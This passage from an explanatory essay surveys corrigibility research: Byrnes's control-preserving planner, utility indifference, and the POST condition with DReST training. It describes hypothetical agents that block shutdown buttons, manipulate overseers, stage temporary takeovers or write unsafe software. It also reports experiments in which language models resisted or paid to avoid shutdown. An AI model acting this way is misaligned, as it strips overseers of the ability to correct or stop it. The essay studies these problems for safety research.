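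Critics have also questioned whether the answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to surveys about values can change a lot with the format of the question. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer to questions about lives in different countries, it usually did. Fitted utilities can also make a bias toward the first option look like indifference, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time once both orders are averaged.

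A utility function that fits a model's answers well might also have little to do with what the model does when it acts. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open-ended questions. The largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, which is well above chance, but they were still answering questions, and their choices had no consequences.

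### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Garbacea, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models goals and measured how fully the models used their abilities to reach them. In a block-building setting, they first tested separate skills, such as measuring blocks and planning, and used the results to estimate how well each model could do on a task that combined them. A model that can measure and plan but builds without measuring first gets a low score for goal-directedness, even if its tower is taller than that of a less able model.

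Most of the models performed below their ability. Their scores were fairly consistent from task to task, and urging them to try hard made only a moderate difference. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer agents may well do better. The test also measures whether a model pursues a goal that someone has just given it, so an AI could score perfectly and still have no goal of its own once the task was finished.

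In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because researchers have to decide beforehand what would count as a goal, whether they infer goals from behaviour or look for them in a model's internal states. The triangle that ran in circles on its grid partly supports this conclusion, since it counted as a device only because running in circles wasn't on the list of possible goals. But once two researchers agree on a list, they can test which goal on it best predicts what a system does next. For example, they could give the coding agent a chance to edit the tests and see whether it does.

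## Can an agent care about its conduct as well as about results, and stay correctable?

If training gives an AI the wrong aims, its developers will want to switch it off or retrain it. A corrigible AI doesn't resist this, and doesn't manipulate people into or out of doing it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) also ask in *Corrigibility* that such an AI repair its shutdown button if the button breaks, or at least report the fault, and that any AI it builds be corrigible too.

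### Why final-state preferences get in the way

An agent that cares only about the final state has a stake in whether it is shut down, because shutdown nearly always changes that state. Suppose the agent wants paperclips and expects a million if it keeps running but only a thousand if someone switches it off. It has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If it expected to be replaced by a machine that would make even more paperclips, it would have a reason to press the switch itself. It would have no reason to interfere if it considered the two futures exactly equally good, but almost any new information could break the tie.

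Giving the agent a kinder aim doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it wants whatever final state its overseer would want. Byrnes points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that it might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn exactly what they prefer, and then bring that about. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers plan to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

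### Byrnes's planner

Byrnes suggests letting the agent care about how things go as well as how they end. His imaginary AI scores many possible plans separately on how well they fit two ideas, that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and that "the humans will remain in control". It combines each plan's two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and carries out the plan with the best total.

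The number of paperclips is a fact about the final state, but whether people remained in control depends on what happened along the way. Byrnes compares remaining in control to going to a football game, an idea that covers getting there, watching, and what happens afterwards. People routinely plan for things like this, and he expects future AI systems to be able to do so too.

The wording of the second idea matters, because "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" would permit a temporary takeover. Suppose the AI is choosing among three plans for the next ten years. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the total is a plain average of the scores.

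| Plan | Paperclips | People wind up in control | People remain in control | Total with "wind up" | Total with "remain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work under supervision | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Take over, then hand back control in year nine | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Take over for good | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first wording, the temporary takeover wins. With the second, the AI works under supervision.

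The result also depends on how the AI combines the scores. If control counted for only a fifth of the total, working under supervision would score 0.68 and taking over permanently would score 0.8. If the paperclip score had no upper limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any fixed score for control. Even a sensible weighting can fail if the control score is just the share of the ten years that people spend in charge. Seizing power for one month would then lower that score by less than 0.01, so the AI would do it for a modest gain in paperclips. A safer rule would reject every plan that includes a takeover before comparing the rest.

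### Objections to the planner

The AI's idea of people remaining in control might break down in unfamiliar situations. If an AI writes every briefing that a government reads, it may be hard to say whether the government is still in control. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when the associations that make up a concept no longer go together, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He considers this a hard, open question, and is not certain that remaining in control is exactly the right idea. The AI might need several ideas, such as being helpful and behaving as its programmers intended.

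One commenter expected the AI to look for plans that fool whatever part of it recognises corrigible behaviour. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own understanding of what saving it means, so she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But Sally and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count, and each might think the other was exploiting a loophole. A planner will come across many more of these cases if it searches far more plans than a person could.

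The AI might also remove its concern for human control, or build a successor without it. Byrnes replies that a plan to do either would score badly on keeping people in control, so the AI wouldn't choose it. Leaving the takeover to another AI wouldn't satisfy the preference either, because it covers more than the AI's own conduct. Byrnes admits that this doesn't cover an AI that changes itself without realising what the change will do.

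Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about people. He compares this advantage to that of an AI that is free to remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories rusting. He doesn't regard the competitive disadvantage as a flaw in his design, because his planner can still invent things and carry out long plans. People also care about more than results, and they have invented rocket engines. He is more worried about the disadvantage created by extra precautions, such as having the AI wait for human approval.

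Another commenter suggested going further and building systems with no preferences about the future at all. Byrnes thinks these would be too weak. He expects that someone will eventually build a dangerous AI that plans for the future, and he wants a safe AI that can do original research to help deal with it.

### What would happen if people chose otherwise

A harder objection is that being able to switch an AI off isn't a fact about what actually happens. People might never use the switch, but they want the AI to stop if they do.

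Byrnes at first thought that preferences over histories could capture this. He proposed ranking histories where nobody presses the switch first, those where someone presses it and the AI stops second, and those where someone presses it and the AI keeps running last. He meant this as the person's ranking, but the commenter who had raised the objection considered what an AI would do with it. Suppose the three kinds of history are worth 2, 1 and 0, and someone is about to press the switch. The AI gets 1 if it lets them press it and then stops. If talking them out of it takes away only 0.5, the AI gets 2 minus 0.5, or 1.5, by doing that instead. The ranking rewards the AI when pressing and stopping occur together, but people want the pressing to cause the stopping.

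Byrnes replied that the AI could instead rank whole histories by how corrigibly it behaves in them, giving low scores to histories in which it disables the switch or manipulates people. This removes the incentive to talk people out of pressing the switch, as long as the scoring recognises manipulation. But if nobody presses the switch all year, an AI that would have obeyed and an AI that would have ignored it can produce exactly the same history, and so get the same score. The same problem arose earlier with the friend who might have shouted if you had stayed, and with policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Byrnes says the concept he has in mind involves causes and what would have happened. His planner would therefore have to judge a plan partly by where it would lead if people changed their minds.

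Another critic complained that Byrnes had given no mathematics. The critic argued that if the proposal worked, Byrnes should be able to describe a toy world and write down a utility function for people remaining in control. MIRI's researchers had tried harder and more concretely, and the critic took their failure as evidence that the problem was difficult. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise fuzzy ideas that extend over time, although human brains clearly use them. He was rebutting a claim that this line of research was doomed, and hadn't claimed to have a plan that would work. He has since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

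That is a reasonable defence of a research direction, but the critic is right about what is missing. The table of three plans was easy to fill in only because we decided by hand which plans kept people in control.

### What the 2015 paper had already tried

In his essay, Byrnes at first overlooked that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues had already let an agent's utility depend on its conduct. They used a function U(a₁, o, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the agent's first and second actions and o is an observation showing whether people have pressed the shutdown button. Including the actions in the utility function wasn't enough to make the agent corrigible.

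The programmers give the agent two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt at describing what the agent should normally do, and U_S rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if someone does. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The agent expects 7 if it leaves the button alone. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it gets 9, so it blocks the button. If shutting down were worth 20 instead, the agent would want people to press the button, and might misbehave to make them press it.

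We could set both values to 10, but they won't stay equal. If the agent won the lottery, for example, it could achieve more by staying on and would again have a reason to block the button.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way round this. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that cares about the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator, so Armstrong wanted it not to care. Soares and colleagues use a version of his method, which adds a correction to the value of shutting down:

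U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if someone does,

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

E stands for the expected value, given the first action and whether anyone presses the button. In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent gets 10 either way. If it pays 1 to block the button, it gets only 9. In general, an action's expected utility is

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].

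Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't accept even a tiny loss just to change the chance of a press. This improves on the simple combination, but it still has a flaw. As the last equation shows, the agent chooses its first action as though nobody will ever press the button.

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If the software stops the machines when someone presses the button, the agent loses work worth 0.1. Otherwise, the machines will keep running after the agent shuts down, an outcome to which U_S assigns −1,000. The agent expects 9.9 with the safe software, whether or not anyone presses the button. It expects 10 with the unsafe software, because f rises to 1,010 and cancels the whole penalty, so it writes the unsafe software. For the same reason, it won't make any effort to ensure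 that the AI systems it builds obey shutdown commands.

The second failure is that the agent may arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N given that nobody presses the button is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on how the coin lands. If it couldn't reach its own button, it might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck so that people would press the button.

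Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the second problem, but they found the first harder. One of Byrnes's commenters, who has written papers on indifference methods, considers the problem of making them work largely closed, though he acknowledges that MIRI doesn't agree.

*Corrigibility* also warns against simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for kinds of deception that the penalty's definition missed. The paper compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The warning applies to Byrnes's planner if its score for human control works like a penalty on a strong desire for paperclips, but applies less if the planner, like Sally, wants what the score describes.

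### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2024) proved a theorem that helps to organise these proposals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out its assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and meet some other common conditions, and it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. It is also indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with its shutdown button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from shutting down will reliably try to stop people pressing the button, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

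One way out is to make the agent care about interfering, as Byrnes's planner does. Thornley prefers to leave it with no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time.
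- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random, even with unequal chances. These preferences are incomplete, like those of the diner who couldn't rank anchovy, so no single utility function represents them.

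According to Thornley and colleagues, such an agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown only if it could choose exactly how long it runs. In the real world its actions only change the odds, and most options leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. In those cases, they argue, POST and some further conditions that capable agents would probably meet imply that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything of value just to shift the odds between shutting down early and shutting down late.

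Comparing two options one trajectory length at a time shows informally why. Suppose the first option does better whether shutdown comes early or late. The agent has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it has no reason to choose the second option, even if that option makes a late shutdown much more likely.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state a stronger version that also covers options that do better at one length and worse at another. Write u(X | l) for the expected utility of option X if shutdown comes after length l. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser weights each of these numbers by the probability of that length:

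EU(X) = Σ Pr(l | X) u(X | l).

The neutral agent leaves out the probabilities. If X and Y both give some chance to exactly the same lengths, it chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l).

Cullen and colleagues compare this to how you might act if you were certain you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment. The rule doesn't cover options that make different lengths possible.

An example from the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* shows the difference. An AI is summarising a legal case, and its score depends on how long it runs. It can spend some of its time writing a script that makes an early shutdown less likely.

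| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score | Sum without the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script makes its work worse whenever shutdown comes.

### Training agents to be neutral

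To train agents this way, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent plays many rounds in the same small grid, where it collects coins. In one grid, each round ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one.

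If the agent collects coins worth c in round i, its reward, leaving out the usual discount for later moves, is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a round of the length it chose, so the best short round and the best long round both give c/m = 1. N is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a second round with c/m = 1 earns 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice of length and 1.05 if it switches. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does the equivalent for any number of lengths.

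They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.81 if it chooses one three quarters of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measure usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 rounds in a single grid, simple agents had learned to be useful and neutral, without needing many more rounds than agents with an ordinary reward.

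Those agents were tested on the same grids they were trained on. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In the October update, agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 for neutrality with two learning algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that having to act at random stopped the agents from memorising the training grids.

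The same project trained language models on 2,048 questions that asked when they would like to be shut down and how good a piece of work they would deliver. The first results depended partly on the order of the options. The researchers reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options, and let the models reason before answering. After DReST training, four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training. They still almost always chose the better piece of work for the shutdown time they had picked.

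None of the training questions involved chance. The harder test was whether the models would also decline to pay for better odds of a late shutdown, in questions like the one about the legal case. This is how often they chose to pay:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
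| Gemma 4 12B | 99% | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81% | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

In the last two columns, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

DReST moved all four models in the predicted direction. A fully neutral model would have scored 0% on every test, but on the main test all four still paid about two thirds of the time or more. The models were choosing between descriptions of imaginary shutdowns, so we don't know whether training would change what they did if someone tried to stop them in the middle of a real task.

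The results suggest that DReST did not just make the models' answers more random. Random answers would pull every rate towards 50%, but two of the rates fell slightly below it. The models also behaved sensibly on other questions. They changed the odds at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work, and they almost never gave anything up to be shut down earlier.

### What neutrality costs

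Thorstad argues that POST makes agents sacrifice too much for safety, and that the measure of usefulness does not register this loss. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. A sensible agent would always press the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time, yet it counts as perfectly useful because it collects all it can in whichever game it plays. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one offered 1, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins, and it would still choose the short game half the time however large the long game's prize became.

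With two lengths, an agent that chooses evenly always keeps at least half of what it could have had, but with ten it might keep only a tenth. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense when they can't choose exactly how long they run, and the researchers plan to test this.

Some of the disadvantage can't be separated from the benefit. In the legal case example, the neutral agent gives up 0.4 points of expected score by leaving the odds alone. An agent that won't give up those points uses resources to avoid shutdown, which is the behaviour Thornley wants to prevent.

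Thorstad also doubts that we need such an unusual remedy. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. An AI that cared about respecting people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running in general and prefer to stop when asked. It would then care whether it had ignored a request, so Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply. A request to shut down would also be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. Thornley thinks it would be difficult to directly train an aversion to interfering with the button, but Thorstad replies that we'd need to do so only if the AI cared very little about what people want.

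This is a preference about conduct, like those in Byrnes's planner, and it has the same weakness as the ranking of three histories. If a dog would obey an order to stop eating but most wants to eat undisturbed, it has a reason to stay out of earshot. The AI could have a similar reason to avoid receiving requests, so it would also need a preference against avoiding them.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown otherwise. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models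 by also explaining how to shut down. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. But the tasks were harmless, so we can't infer much from the results about whether systems with more to lose would comply.

POST also leaves out parts of corrigibility. Retraining an agent while it runs may not change its lifetime, so it could still have reasons to resist, though people could shut it down first and then retrain it. POST also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown, if that would help it whether it shut down early or late. Thornley accepts this, but points out that the easiest agents to build would be copies, which would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

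Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case training gives an agent bad aims. It is useful for that only if training can instil POST more reliably than good aims. He expects this to be possible because POST is a simple condition and trainers can easily observe how long an agent ran, whereas they may struggle to judge whether it behaved well. The researchers haven't yet compared how reliably training instils each.
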